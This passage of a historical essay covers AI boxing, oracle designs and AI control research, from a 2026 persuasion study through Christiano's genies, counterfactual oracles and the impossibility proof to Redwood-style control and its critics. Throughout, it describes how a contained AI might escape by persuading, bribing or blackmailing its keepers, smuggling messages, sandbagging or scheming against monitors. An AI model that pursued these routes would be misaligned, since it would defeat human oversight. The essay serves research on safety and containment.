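| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | About eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 |
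| AI | 6 models | Written instructions | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. The top prize was £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned more for each conversation the closer they came to the AI's results. The returning debaters had a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still finished about four points behind it. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and none was above the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

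The fourth experiment came closer to measuring an action by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Their partners were either Claude Opus 4.6 or canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The average gift rose over the comparison chat by 21 pence with the AI and by about 7 pence with the canvassers.

Much of the AI's advantage came from the amount it could write. Its average reply was 294 words long and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This result supports the early proposals to narrow the channel between an AI and its keepers. Later writers proposed a much narrower channel, using oracles that can give only a few possible answers. But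 the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a champion debater with hours of preparation, so slowing it down did not make it harmless.

Participants also mostly failed to notice false statements. The share of a partner's factual claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. This result is relevant to gatekeepers who hope to judge an AI by what it tells them.

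In September 2026 the researchers followed up with all the participants. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

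The sample is large, but it consists of people who sign up for online surveys, and their partners were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they hired, and that the AI may not outperform persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. Results may also differ in speech or face to face. They published 24 example conversations and, like Yudkowsky, withheld the rest. Their institute's policy required this because transcripts often contain personal data and could help somebody train a more persuasive model. They did release the measurements from every conversation, which Yudkowsky did not, so other researchers can check the results.

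### An opinion and a locked door

Unlike a guard, these participants had not been told to refuse and would not have lost a job for agreeing. Somebody who moves from 40 to 53 on a question of public policy breaks no promise, risks nothing, and may have learned something. The donation cost at most a pound, which the researchers had just given the participants, and it went to a respected charity.

A guard can keep the door shut without winning the argument. A bank clerk still asks for identification when he can find no fault in a customer's story, because the rule does not depend on how good the story is. This is the main reason to doubt that we can learn much about guards from an average shift of 13 points. A guard whose willingness to open the door rises from 5 to 18 on the same scale still keeps it shut. He also knows beforehand that his partner may want to get out, whereas the participants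 had no such warning.

Other differences favour the AI. The AI's effect on participants' opinions faded within months, but a guard needs to be convinced only long enough to let the AI out. The participants spoke to an unfamiliar AI for a quarter of an hour, while a guard might work with the same AI every day for a year and come to rely on it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested neither repeated conversations nor large stakes, though they do mention that a misaligned AI might try to influence the people who audit it.

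An average also obscures the few people who are persuaded most, and they matter most for containment. If one conversation in a thousand ended with someone releasing the AI, a company where 500 employees each talked to it once a day, and each had the power to release it, should expect a release about every two days. The simplest remedy is the one in Wales's story, where the people who talk to the AI cannot release it.

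## Oracles, impossibility proofs and the decline of boxing, 2008 to 2022

On 3 October 2009 David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, spoke at the Singularity Summit in New York, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute. He discussed how people might keep control of an intelligence explosion. Over the next decade philosophers and computer scientists wrote papers about boxing that included definitions, reward formulas and a proof. During the same period, many people on the forums where the debate had developed came to see boxing as a beginner's idea.

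### Chalmers's leakproof world

Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, reported the next day that Chalmers expected simulated evolution to be the most plausible and safest route to superintelligence. People would breed AI systems inside a simulated world, much as Robert Bradbury had suggested to the Extropians in 1999. They would provide no way out (no "red pills", after the film *The Matrix*), send nothing in, and go slowly. Bradbury had worried about what an AI might do to the outside world, whereas Chalmers thought the key was "preventing information from leaking in", because an AI that could see how its keepers reacted could learn to manipulate them.

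Wood's readers criticized the idea. Martin Budden called it repugnant, arrogant and ill-advised. He cited the security expert Bruce Schneier's maxim that anyone can design a cipher that they themselves cannot break, and thought the same was true of simulated worlds. A commenter called gwern objected that a simulated world rich enough to grow an AI would need constant repairs and adjustments, which would all send information in, and that ordinary programs had often detected that they were running on a simulated computer. Darren Reynolds wrote that a simulation from which no information ever came out would be pointless.

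Chalmers made this last point himself when he published his argument in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. Nothing that happens inside a truly leakproof world can affect anything outside it. But people build an AI to get something from it, so they must at least look at it, and what they see affects them.

The leak is dangerous because the keepers have the power to release the AI. Chalmers assumed that they would keep some way of connecting it to the internet or giving it a body, since many of its benefits would depend on that. If a superintelligence could talk to them, it could describe the diseases it would cure, or work out from human psychology which messages would get it released. Even without talking, if it had read human texts, it could predict how its observers would react and behave in whatever way would make them release it.

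The keepers therefore have to block information in both directions. Chalmers thought they would fail at that too, because a clever inhabitant could infer something about its keepers from the design of its world, as Yudkowsky had argued in 1999. He imagined an "unintelligent design" movement that would search the world for evidence of its creators' weaknesses. Even an AI that found no such evidence might try escape plans in case somebody was watching.

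The first step of this argument is certain but shows very little, because information can leak without the AI escaping, just as a prison governor can read a prisoner's letters without releasing the prisoner. Whether a leak leads to a release depends on how well the AI understands its observers and how much power those observers have. Chalmers was confident that it would only for an AI far above human level, of which he wrote that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will". He thought containment had better prospects with the first systems at or somewhat above human level. For those he recommended simulated worlds, which he considered almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body.

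Chalmers also suggested giving such a world simple physics and running the AIs' minds as separate programs outside it. When the inhabitants examined their bodies, they would find no brains, and they would probably conclude, like Descartes, that the mind is not physical. They would also find it hard to rewrite their own minds, which would slow any intelligence explosion and give people time to study them. If the inhabitants turned out badly, the keepers could leave them in isolation. Chalmers wrote that switching off conscious beings would be a form of genocide, but that the keepers could slow the simulation's clock. If the inhabitants turned out well, the keepers could first allow limited communication, and later give them bodies and access to their own code.

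The rule against input partly answers Carl Feynman's 2001 question about when to let a jailed AI out. Feynman's superintelligence knew it had jailers, so they could not infer its goals from its good behaviour. An AI that has no idea that anyone is watching has no reason to fake good behaviour. However, the method works only for an AI that has learned nothing about people, which rules out language models.

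The journal invited commentaries on the paper. In his published reply, *The Singularity*, Chalmers thanked everyone who wrote the 26 contributions, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012) formally defined the "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure box. He claimed only that it might delay the harm while people benefited from the superintelligence.

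### What a hostile genie is good for

In December 2010, Paul Christiano, then a mathematics student, posted *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* on LessWrong. He suggested putting an unfriendly AI in a box and asking it to make a friendly one. He assumed, optimistically, that researchers would by then have a way to verify friendliness automatically. Two days later he posed a more general question in the title of a second post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (paulfchristiano, 2010).

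In the post, a genie far cleverer than all human scientists combined wants to destroy civilisation. It sits in a bottle, and everything it says must pass through a filter that its owner controls. The owner can destroy the genie or release it into another world, where it can't harm people. The genie wants to avoid destruction even more than it wants to hurt anyone, which gives the owner some leverage. The owner can also conjure as many new genies as necessary.

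Christiano chose problems whose answers a computer can check, such as finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A filter that blocks everything except a valid proof could still let through a threat or a trick, because a theorem has many valid proofs and the genie could pick one that contained it. One commenter described the danger as correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

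So Christiano had the filter report only a single bit: whether the genie had supplied a valid proof. The filter would accept messages for ten minutes and always report exactly when that time was up, so the genie could not signal through the timing of the report. Lampson had worried about the same kind of channel in 1973.

The owner can build a whole proof from these single bits. The owner asks one genie for a proof one digit long, a new genie for a proof two digits long, and so on until one succeeds. If that happens at three digits, the owner then asks another genie for a three-digit proof that begins with 0. If the answer is no, the proof must begin with 1, and the owner asks the next genie for one that begins with 10. The owner ends up with the shortest proof the genies could find, and the first in numerical order among proofs of that length. No genie chose this proof, since a genie can't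 make the filter report a proof that doesn't exist and is destroyed if it hides one that does.

This takes about two questions per digit, or two trillion questions for a proof a trillion digits long. Christiano knew a method that needs only about 80. Each question can halve the range of possible lengths, so about 40 are enough to find the right length among a trillion. About 40 more are needed to find how many random conditions to add so that only one proof satisfies them all. The last genie can then send its whole message, because only one message will get through.

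Yudkowsky objected that the genies could cooperate without communicating, since each could predict what the others would do in the same situation. They might all refuse to supply harmless proofs and hold out for a proof that would free a genie to serve them all. Christiano replied that no genie would accept destruction for the sake of a later genie's success. Another commenter agreed with his logic but doubted his assumption, because a genie that took over the world might find a way to undo its own punishment. Christiano later added a note that he could not prove how a rational agent would behave, and a second note saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all."

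The question behind Christiano's scheme outlasted the scheme itself. He assumed the AI was hostile and asked which jobs people could still safely give it, whereas the Extropians had mostly asked whether a box would hold and had treated any useful output as a weakness in it. His answer was to give it only jobs in which a machine can check the result and the AI has no say in which correct result people receive. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* also points out that an answer nobody has chosen may still be harmful if, for example, almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity.

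He wanted to use such a box only briefly, until the AI's work had helped people reach a more stable position. He wrote, "I do not think AI boxing is a good idea", and explained that he studied it because people might not be able to choose when a dangerous AI became possible. AI control researchers now study much the same problem in far weaker systems.

One reader of the companion post objected that such boxes were too difficult and that their designers were bound to miss something. Another thought Christiano should take it as a compliment that his idea was formal enough for someone to imagine proving that it failed.

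### The case for and against oracles

Christiano's genie only answers questions, which makes it an oracle. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, Bostrom was the first to suggest that name. In his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky had already argued against relying on such machines. He held that an AI can't answer hard questions without a goal of answering them, and that this goal leads to others, such as finding efficient ways to solve problems, improving its own code and acquiring information. In his view, the AI becomes a powerful search for whatever serves the goal, and he found it frightening to be near such a search. Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* summarises a related argument that very few of the things an oracle could believe are true, so something in it has to select the true ones, and that selection is itself a process with a goal.

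This is a good reply to anyone who thinks of an oracle as an encyclopaedia. But a chess program also searches powerfully for ways to reach a goal, and it never tries to acquire a faster computer, because it chooses only among chess moves. An oracle becomes dangerous in the way Yudkowsky feared if it can also make plans about the world, including plans for how to find an answer. A machine that solves unfamiliar scientific problems might well need to make such plans.

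*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is a long academic study of oracles. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had taken part in the Extropians' discussions, and by 2012 all three authors worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They turned to oracles because making a superintelligence safe in general had proved "considerably harder than expected". An oracle affects the world only through its answers, so the people running it need to guard only that channel and can decide not to act on what it tells them.

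The main argument against an oracle is that it could use the same channel to get itself released, by pretending to be benevolent, bribing or blackmailing its users, or giving answers whose effects would eventually free it. The paper considers several precautions, including physical security, ways to measure an oracle's accuracy, limits on what people may ask, and "utility indifference", which means adjusting an AI's rewards so that it gains nothing by making a particular event more or less likely. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

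In a later forum exchange, one participant claimed that everyone who had done useful work on oracles knew that containment was not enough. The participant argued that the world would end if several organisations had oracles for long, so the real question was whether someone with the only oracle could use a six-month lead to save it. Another participant replied that the papers by Chalmers, Yampolskiy and the Oxford group did not say this. They discussed only whether containment was feasible, which left the impression that successful containment would be enough. The first participant's point repeated Vinge's 1993 argument from competition, which the formal work on oracles had largely left out.

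### Limiting what an AI can do, or shaping what it wants

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided the ways of controlling a superintelligence into "capability control", which limits what it can do, and "motivation selection", which shapes what it wants. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists four methods in each class. Most of these methods had appeared in some form in the earlier debate.

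| Class | Method | What people would do | An earlier or related idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Isolate the AI physically, or limit the information it exchanges | Atkins's secure building, 1998 |
| Capability control | Incentives | Make it depend on rewards that people control | Christiano's genies, 2010 |
| Capability control | Stunting | Give it inferior hardware or data | Rogers's limits on computing power, 2000 |
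| Capability control | Tripwires | Shut it down automatically at signs of danger | Yudkowsky's improvements counter, 2001 |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Program in ethical principles | Asimov's laws of robotics |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Teach it to stay within certain limits | An oracle that wants only to answer questions |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for finding better moral rules | Yudkowsky's plan to work out what people would want if they knew more, 2004 |
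| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Start from a benign mind, such as a human one, and extend it | Leitl's wish to copy human minds first, 2002 |

The division made it easier to see that a developer can combine the two. A box might for a while hold an AI whose goals are wrong, and good goals matter most once the box has failed. But the division also implied a ranking. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, cited Bostrom's book for what he called general agreement that capability control is "at best" a temporary measure. That is a serious fault in a final solution, but not in a precaution for the months in which a developer tests a new system.

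### An oracle that is paid only when nobody reads its answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for oracle designs that would be safe and useful even under worst-case assumptions. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that its box has no physical flaws, but that at least one of the answers it could give will eventually get it released. Release brings the oracle the highest possible reward, so it will give such an answer if it can choose freely.

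One way to remove an oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers is to switch it off before anyone reads its answer, but then it also has no reason to answer well. The "counterfactual oracle" gives it a reason by rewarding accuracy on rare, randomly chosen occasions when the answer is hidden from everyone. On those occasions, an automatic system waits for the actual outcome, scores the answer against it, and rewards the oracle accordingly. On all other occasions, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read its answer.

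Suppose that someone asks for a number F, such as a share price three months from now, and the oracle answers o. Let S(F, o) be the score for accuracy, and let I equal 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

R = I × S(F, o)

If the system hides the answer with probability p, the expected reward is

p × (expected score when nobody reads the answer) + (1 − p) × 0

The second term covers the cases in which people read the answer, and it is zero whatever they do. The first term covers only cases in which nobody reads the answer, so the answer can't affect F. The oracle can therefore increase its reward only by predicting F more accurately for a world in which its answer stays hidden.

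The score also has to reward honesty. Armstrong and O'Rourke used a "proper scoring rule", under which the oracle's best answer is the average it actually expects. A simple one is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². If the average for the hidden case is m, the expected score is −(variance of F) − (m − o)². The oracle can't change the variance, so it does best with o = m. For example, suppose it expects an average price of 50 in the hidden case, but predicts that an answer of 90 would start a buying panic and lead to its release. If p is one in a hundred, answering 90 lowers its expected score by 0.01 × 40², or 16 points, and the panic adds nothing to its score.

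Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If investors saw it, a company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden, but not when investors saw them. It learned to predict 6 for a company that would have earned 6, and the company then earned 7.8 because investors had read the prediction.

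That error is a tradeoff of the design. An oracle rewarded in the ordinary way would score higher by predicting 10.5 for the same company, because that prediction would cause a profit of exactly 10.5. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to change the world to fit its answer. Its answers can also serve as warnings. If it predicts that a dam will fail, engineers who read the prediction can repair the dam, making the prediction false.

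When the warning is randomly hidden, however, nobody repairs the dam. Somebody must also find out what happened, or the judge cannot score the oracle's answer. If the question is whether a treatment works, people must be prepared to test it in the hidden cases without having seen the answer. They also must not put the same question to a second oracle when the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

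The design also assumes that the oracle cares only about its reward for the current question. A misaligned oracle that wanted freedom for its own sake would give up the occasional reward and try to get free through the 99 answers in 100 that people read. In Bostrom's terms, the design depends on the oracle's motivation, so it does not help developers who have failed to give their AI even this narrow goal.

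### Eight answers and three bits

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", restricts the machine to a list of answers that people write beforehand, leaving out any that might help it escape. An answer chosen from a list of eight carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because three yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out any item. A typed page of 2,000 characters takes up about 16,000 bits in a computer's memory, which leaves far more room for persuasion.

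If the oracle must pick which of eight listed shares will do best over the next week, its reward can depend on how its choice ranks. It gets 1 for naming the best performer, 6/7 for the second best and 0 for the worst. Unlike the counterfactual oracle's answers, its answers are always read, so it may be able to make them come true. For example, investors might bid up whichever share it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle gave no answer.

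They also showed how to ask an oracle questions whose answers are hard to score. To find out which of several research projects deserves money, people could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Their judgement could be entirely subjective, and a sufficiently intelligent oracle might work out what they wanted without being told.

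Several short answers can add up to a long one. Two answers, each from a list of eight, can combine in 64 ways, and people who checked the eight answers separately have not checked the combinations. In the paper's example, people trust any message of up to five bits but want the answer to a question with 1,024 possibilities, which takes ten bits. They could ask two oracles for half each, but if they can't verify the first half before they have the second, each oracle could supply part of a dangerous message. The remedy is to settle each answer and its reward before asking the next question.

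The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an oracle that answers only yes or no and is reset after each answer, losing its memory. In *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, the mathematician Olle Häggström concluded that such an oracle might in principle still smuggle out a message. He left open whether it could do so in practice, which depends partly on how well it can hide that some of its answers are dishonest.

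An oracle limited to a short list can still recommend a harmful item. If the eight items are drugs and one has a fatal effect that appears years later, the oracle needs only three bits to recommend it. The people who write the list therefore have to make sure that every item is safe to act on, as well as safe to read. This means they can't ask the oracle for anything they could not have thought of themselves. It can still tell them which of eight acceptable options is best, which would be valuable to a company choosing between research projects.

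### A proof about every program

Alfonseca and colleagues argued that containment is impossible in principle. Their proof, published in a journal in 2021, relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly in every case.

To see why, suppose such a program existed. A programmer could use it to build a second program, which takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would finish if run on its own text. The second program loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. If the second program were run on its own text, it would finish if and only if it didn't finish. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist.

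Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two tasks. The first, which their proof concerns, is to test, for any program and input, whether running the program will harm people. The second is to block the program if the test finds harm and allow it if not.

No perfect test for harm exists, because such a test would solve the halting problem, which Turing had proved unsolvable. For any program T and any input, one can write a new program that runs T on that input and, if T finishes, runs a routine that harms people. T runs in isolation and does no harm itself, so the new program harms people if and only if T finishes. Testing the new program for harm would therefore reveal whether T finishes.

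The proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* is correct, but it establishes far less than the title suggests. It shows that no single test can determine for every program whether it is safe. People boxing an AI only need to assess the particular system in the box. For any one program and input, there is a definite answer, and the theorem doesn't rule out finding it. Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, gives the example of a program that plays noughts and crosses, which a person can establish is entirely safe by checking its code.

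Alfonseca and colleagues unintentionally gave another example of a problem that is unsolvable in general, but where people solved the cases they cared about. They discussed "busy beavers", programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method can identify them, and in 2016 the answer was unknown even for programs with five internal states. About 40 programs of that size seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

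Keepers can also accept false alarms. Under the paper's definition, containment has to stop every harmful run and allow all the others. Keepers could instead run only programs that came with a proof of safety and reject the rest, including some harmless ones, without deciding which were harmful. Formal verification works this way, with engineers writing a program in a form that lets them prove what it will do.

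Alfonseca and colleagues answered that verification covers only very restricted programs, and that a superintelligence would need to be much more general to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. That is a reasonable doubt about how useful a verified superintelligence would be, but unlike their original result, it is not a theorem. It also describes a machine with powerful sensors that takes in the state of the whole world, and people box a machine to deny it those things. The proof itself depends on a working box, since T does no harm only because it is isolated.

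They also conceded that nobody can prove that launching an app on a phone won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubted that this "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence, because of how clever the machine is and how little people understand it. Billy Brown gave the same reasons in 1999, and computability theory adds little to them.

Yampolskiy went further in 2020 and argued that there is no such thing as partial safety when human survival is at stake. He focused on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and left easier cases for future work. But he quoted Yudkowsky's warning against calling a problem impossible before studying it closely, since such a claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of. Yudkowsky was writing about Friendly AI, but a supporter of boxing could have made the same argument.

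### How boxing lost favour

In 2010 a newcomer to LessWrong proposed raising AIs in simulated worlds. Readers voted the post down heavily, and an established member called the idea one of the "naive security measures that fail spectacularly against smarter-than-human general AI". The member suggested testing all such ideas by asking whether a group of ten-year-olds could make the same trick work on a brilliant and manipulative adult.

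The newcomer complained that he had received few interesting replies, though his proposal contained some less familiar ideas. People would put information into the simulated world only when they built it, so its inhabitants would not know that anyone was outside. Simple AI systems would turn the inhabitants' inner monologue into searchable text, so one person could monitor a vast number of them. A second member wanted to use many separate AIs, each no cleverer than Einstein, because they would have to communicate to achieve much and their keepers could listen in.

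These two were discussing how to use AI of roughly human ability, the range Brown had passed over in 1999. The established member also raised one of Brown's technical objections, that the shortcuts needed to simulate a whole world would leave traces. But the test with the ten-year-olds assumes a large gap in ability, which the second member planned to avoid.

Others thought people would not use boxes. A commenter on Chalmers's paper wrote that people want machines to help them reach their goals, and that a machine shut away in a virtual world can't do that. Replying to Christiano, another commenter wrote that thousands of programmers already connected their learning systems to the internet without considering the risk. For them, the "box" was the rest of the internet, which blocked most kinds of access for security reasons. The same commenter predicted that smarter programs would bring smarter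 boxes, because the jailers would improve at the same rate as their prisoners.

In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) still largely shared Yudkowsky's 2001 view that safeguards which depend on an AI's ignorance or lack of ingenuity are unsatisfactory in the long term. The Alignment Forum entry on boxing presents doubts about boxes as the general opinion, without attributing them to anyone, and mentions escape methods as speculative as using unknown physics.

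In about 2022 a forum user asked why everybody had given up on boxing. The user accepted that nobody could contain a superintelligence forever, but thought people could still make escape much harder. As an analogy, the user said that the chess program Stockfish would beat them a hundred times in a row even without its queen, but that they could usually win if it also lost its rooks.

One member answered from memory that people had debated boxing ten or fifteen years earlier, that Yudkowsky had played his game twice and won both times, and that the community had mostly stopped talking about boxing afterwards. Yudkowsky had played five games and lost two. The member regretted that the discussion had stopped, because the AI companies now faced no pressure from the community to contain anything, and developers were giving their systems web access and command lines. A third participant said that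 most people had given up on containment and were trying to align AI directly.

Another member disputed this history. This member saw a broad consensus that boxing could not hold an AI for long while its abilities kept growing, but no consensus on whether to do it anyway to gain a few months or even years. These are the impressions of a handful of people, and academic papers on containment kept appearing throughout the period. The members agree, however, that hardly anyone was still pressing companies to box their systems. The last member thought it reasonable to keep AI off the internet, and mentioned a recent argument about WebGPT. OpenAI built WebGPT in 2021 as an oracle, a system that answers questions, and gave it a web browser to look up the answers.

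## AI control for language models since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months companies were connecting language models to search engines, e-mail accounts and programming tools. Developers train such a model instead of writing it line by line, so they can't look up its goals in its code. They can't infer its goals from good behaviour either, a problem Carl Feynman's jailers also had with their imaginary superintelligence. But the companies already had millions of users and no intention of withdrawing their products, so people had to work out how to use AI whose goals they couldn't verify.

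In December 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris, Kshitij Sachan and Fabien Roger, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, proposed that developers adopt safeguards that would prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned and tried to defeat them. The next month, in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued that companies could meet this standard without any fundamental breakthrough. Their claim covered the first systems useful enough to transform research and the economy, but not superintelligence.

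### Premises the mailing lists did not have

In 2002 Yudkowsky had to play the boxed AI himself because no suitable AI existed. Researchers can now give a real model a staged task that includes a chance to do harm, and count how often the safeguards catch harmful actions. They can repeat the same situation a thousand times, wiping the model's memory after each run.

Such tests are less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises them, a problem known as evaluation awareness. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can already tell tests from real use and change their behaviour. Control researchers can partly avoid this problem by instructing a model to attack, which tests the safeguards regardless of what the model would have chosen to do. The result still depends on the stand-in attacker being as capable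 as a truly misaligned model and trying as hard.

These systems also perform near the human range in many tasks. Most of the Extropians expected AI to pass through that range quickly, but language models have spent years in it. Their abilities are very uneven. In 2025 an AI agent (a language model that takes actions with tools, such as running code, over many steps) placed in the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition. Yet Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* lists fabricated information and flawed code among the failures of current systems. A model's average ability therefore matters less to its overseers than its ability at the specific tasks that would let it defeat them.

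Agents work in small steps. An agent may run hundreds of commands to fix a fault in a large program, and the computer can log them all, whereas the oracles of the earlier debate gave a finished answer. If a harmful plan needs ten steps and overseers have an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing each one, all ten escape notice only about 3 per cent of the time. In practice the chances are not fully independent, because a reviewer who misunderstands the first step will probably misunderstand the next.

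People could not read all these logs, but weaker models can help check stronger ones. Drexler's 1986 scheme of mutual checks needed at least one trustworthy system. Control researchers look for one among older, less capable models, which they trust because such models seem unable to carry out a plot, whatever their goals. A weak checker can still be useful, just as a proofreader can find mistakes in a novel they could not have written.

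Testing whether a model lacks an ability is easier than testing whether it has good goals, but a model could also hide what it can do. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call this "sandbagging". Older models have an advantage because people have had more time to find out what they can do.

Finally, control researchers want to lower the risk for a limited period. Yudkowsky rejected temporary safeguards in 2001, when he was planning for a very fast takeoff. AI control is a plan for what the SL4 takeoff dispute termed a soft takeoff. A safeguard that lasts several years is worth having if AI will be useful, roughly human in ability and possibly misaligned for that long.

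### Laboratories and governments take it up

In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangers the company will test for and the precautions each one requires. The revision added the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control, and proposed automated monitoring as a response. The UK's AI Security Institute also set up a team for control research.

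The idea then appeared in documents with much broader backing. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed. They treated loss of control as a possible danger but not a present one. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they found that current systems lack the abilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. They also warned that when agents work on their own, people have less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm.

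By July 2026 "control" was one of four main areas in the Singapore Consensus, alongside risk assessment, building trustworthy systems and making society more resilient. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in a personal capacity, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei and of government institutes in Britain, Japan and Korea. The term is broader there than at Redwood, and covers monitoring and intervening in any system after release, which an engineer might want even for a model that is merely unreliable. But Casper and Mindermann also call for methods that still work when models undermine oversight, and they call this behaviour a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

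They also identify a newer difficulty. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, so the people in charge may struggle to understand the oversight system. Those people then have to check both the AI doing the work and the AI overseeing it. Wider adoption of control research also hasn't ensured that companies apply its methods. According to the Consensus, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

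Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it allocates computing power (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Control matters greatly here because the agents help build their own successors. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin noted in a list of criticisms that Claude, Anthropic's model, already "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

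Another item on Calvin's list was the third version of Anthropic's safety framework, which dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. As Vinge's argument from competition would predict, the company gave up a promise that might have made it lose its lead, while expanding measures that let work continue. The same pressure helps explain why control spread so easily, since a company can still sell an agent after adding monitoring but could not sell one sealed in a box.

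METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's risk report. It questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz.

### The wrong failure?

In January 2025, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published the best-known criticism of the field, *The case against AI control research*. He argued that control researchers had concentrated on a fairly unlikely failure, "scheming", in which an AI hides its goals and works against its developers. He worried more about "slop", AI work that looks good but is wrong.

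In his scenario, a company asks an early and very capable AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI has learned to produce what its evaluators like, so it offers clever arguments that the alignment team's favourite ideas will work. The team can't test these ideas properly because no superintelligence exists yet. The team then builds one, and the ideas fail. Safeguards against sabotage would not have caught the problem, because the AI wasn't trying to sabotage the work.

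A commenter suggested first testing such an AI on problems whose answers people can verify, such as old puzzles in physics. The reply was that success on these is weak evidence about alignment, since an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still write a worthless plan for aligning its successor. Training rewards real solutions where a computer or an experiment can check them, but elsewhere it rewards whatever suits the evaluators' biases.

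Shlegeris agreed that much of this described the field's limits, but he did not think it justified giving control less than, say, 20 per cent of safety research effort. He thought it was plainly good to stop an early AI from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale. He also counted getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of the problem, though the field had mostly studied the simpler task of preventing concentrated disasters. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had found their real disagreement, which was over how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to fix, but had never argued it out.

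Another commenter illustrated the dispute with invented numbers. In this example, early AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by scheming, and superintelligence has a 99 per cent chance of causing one if people survive the first risk. The chance of surviving both is then 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9 per cent. If a billion dollars spent on control cut the first risk to 5 per cent, the chance of surviving both would rise to 0.95 per cent. If the same money spent on alignment instead cut the second risk to 98 per cent, that chance would rise to 1.8 per cent.

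Funding alignment gains eighteen times as much as funding control in this example, but the commenter concluded that both deserved billions because even the smaller gain would be worth the money. The calculation assumes that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of success in either field. On that assumption, money always does more good against the larger of the two risks, so someone who thought the risks were equal would have no reason to prefer alignment. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would dispute the assumption, since they think control needs no breakthrough, and few people would say that about aligning a superintelligence.

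### False comfort and faster research

Successful control might also do harm. One critic feared that if safeguards prevent small disasters from limited AI, the public and the companies will never become alarmed enough to deal with the large one. The critic felt torn about control research but did not oppose it.

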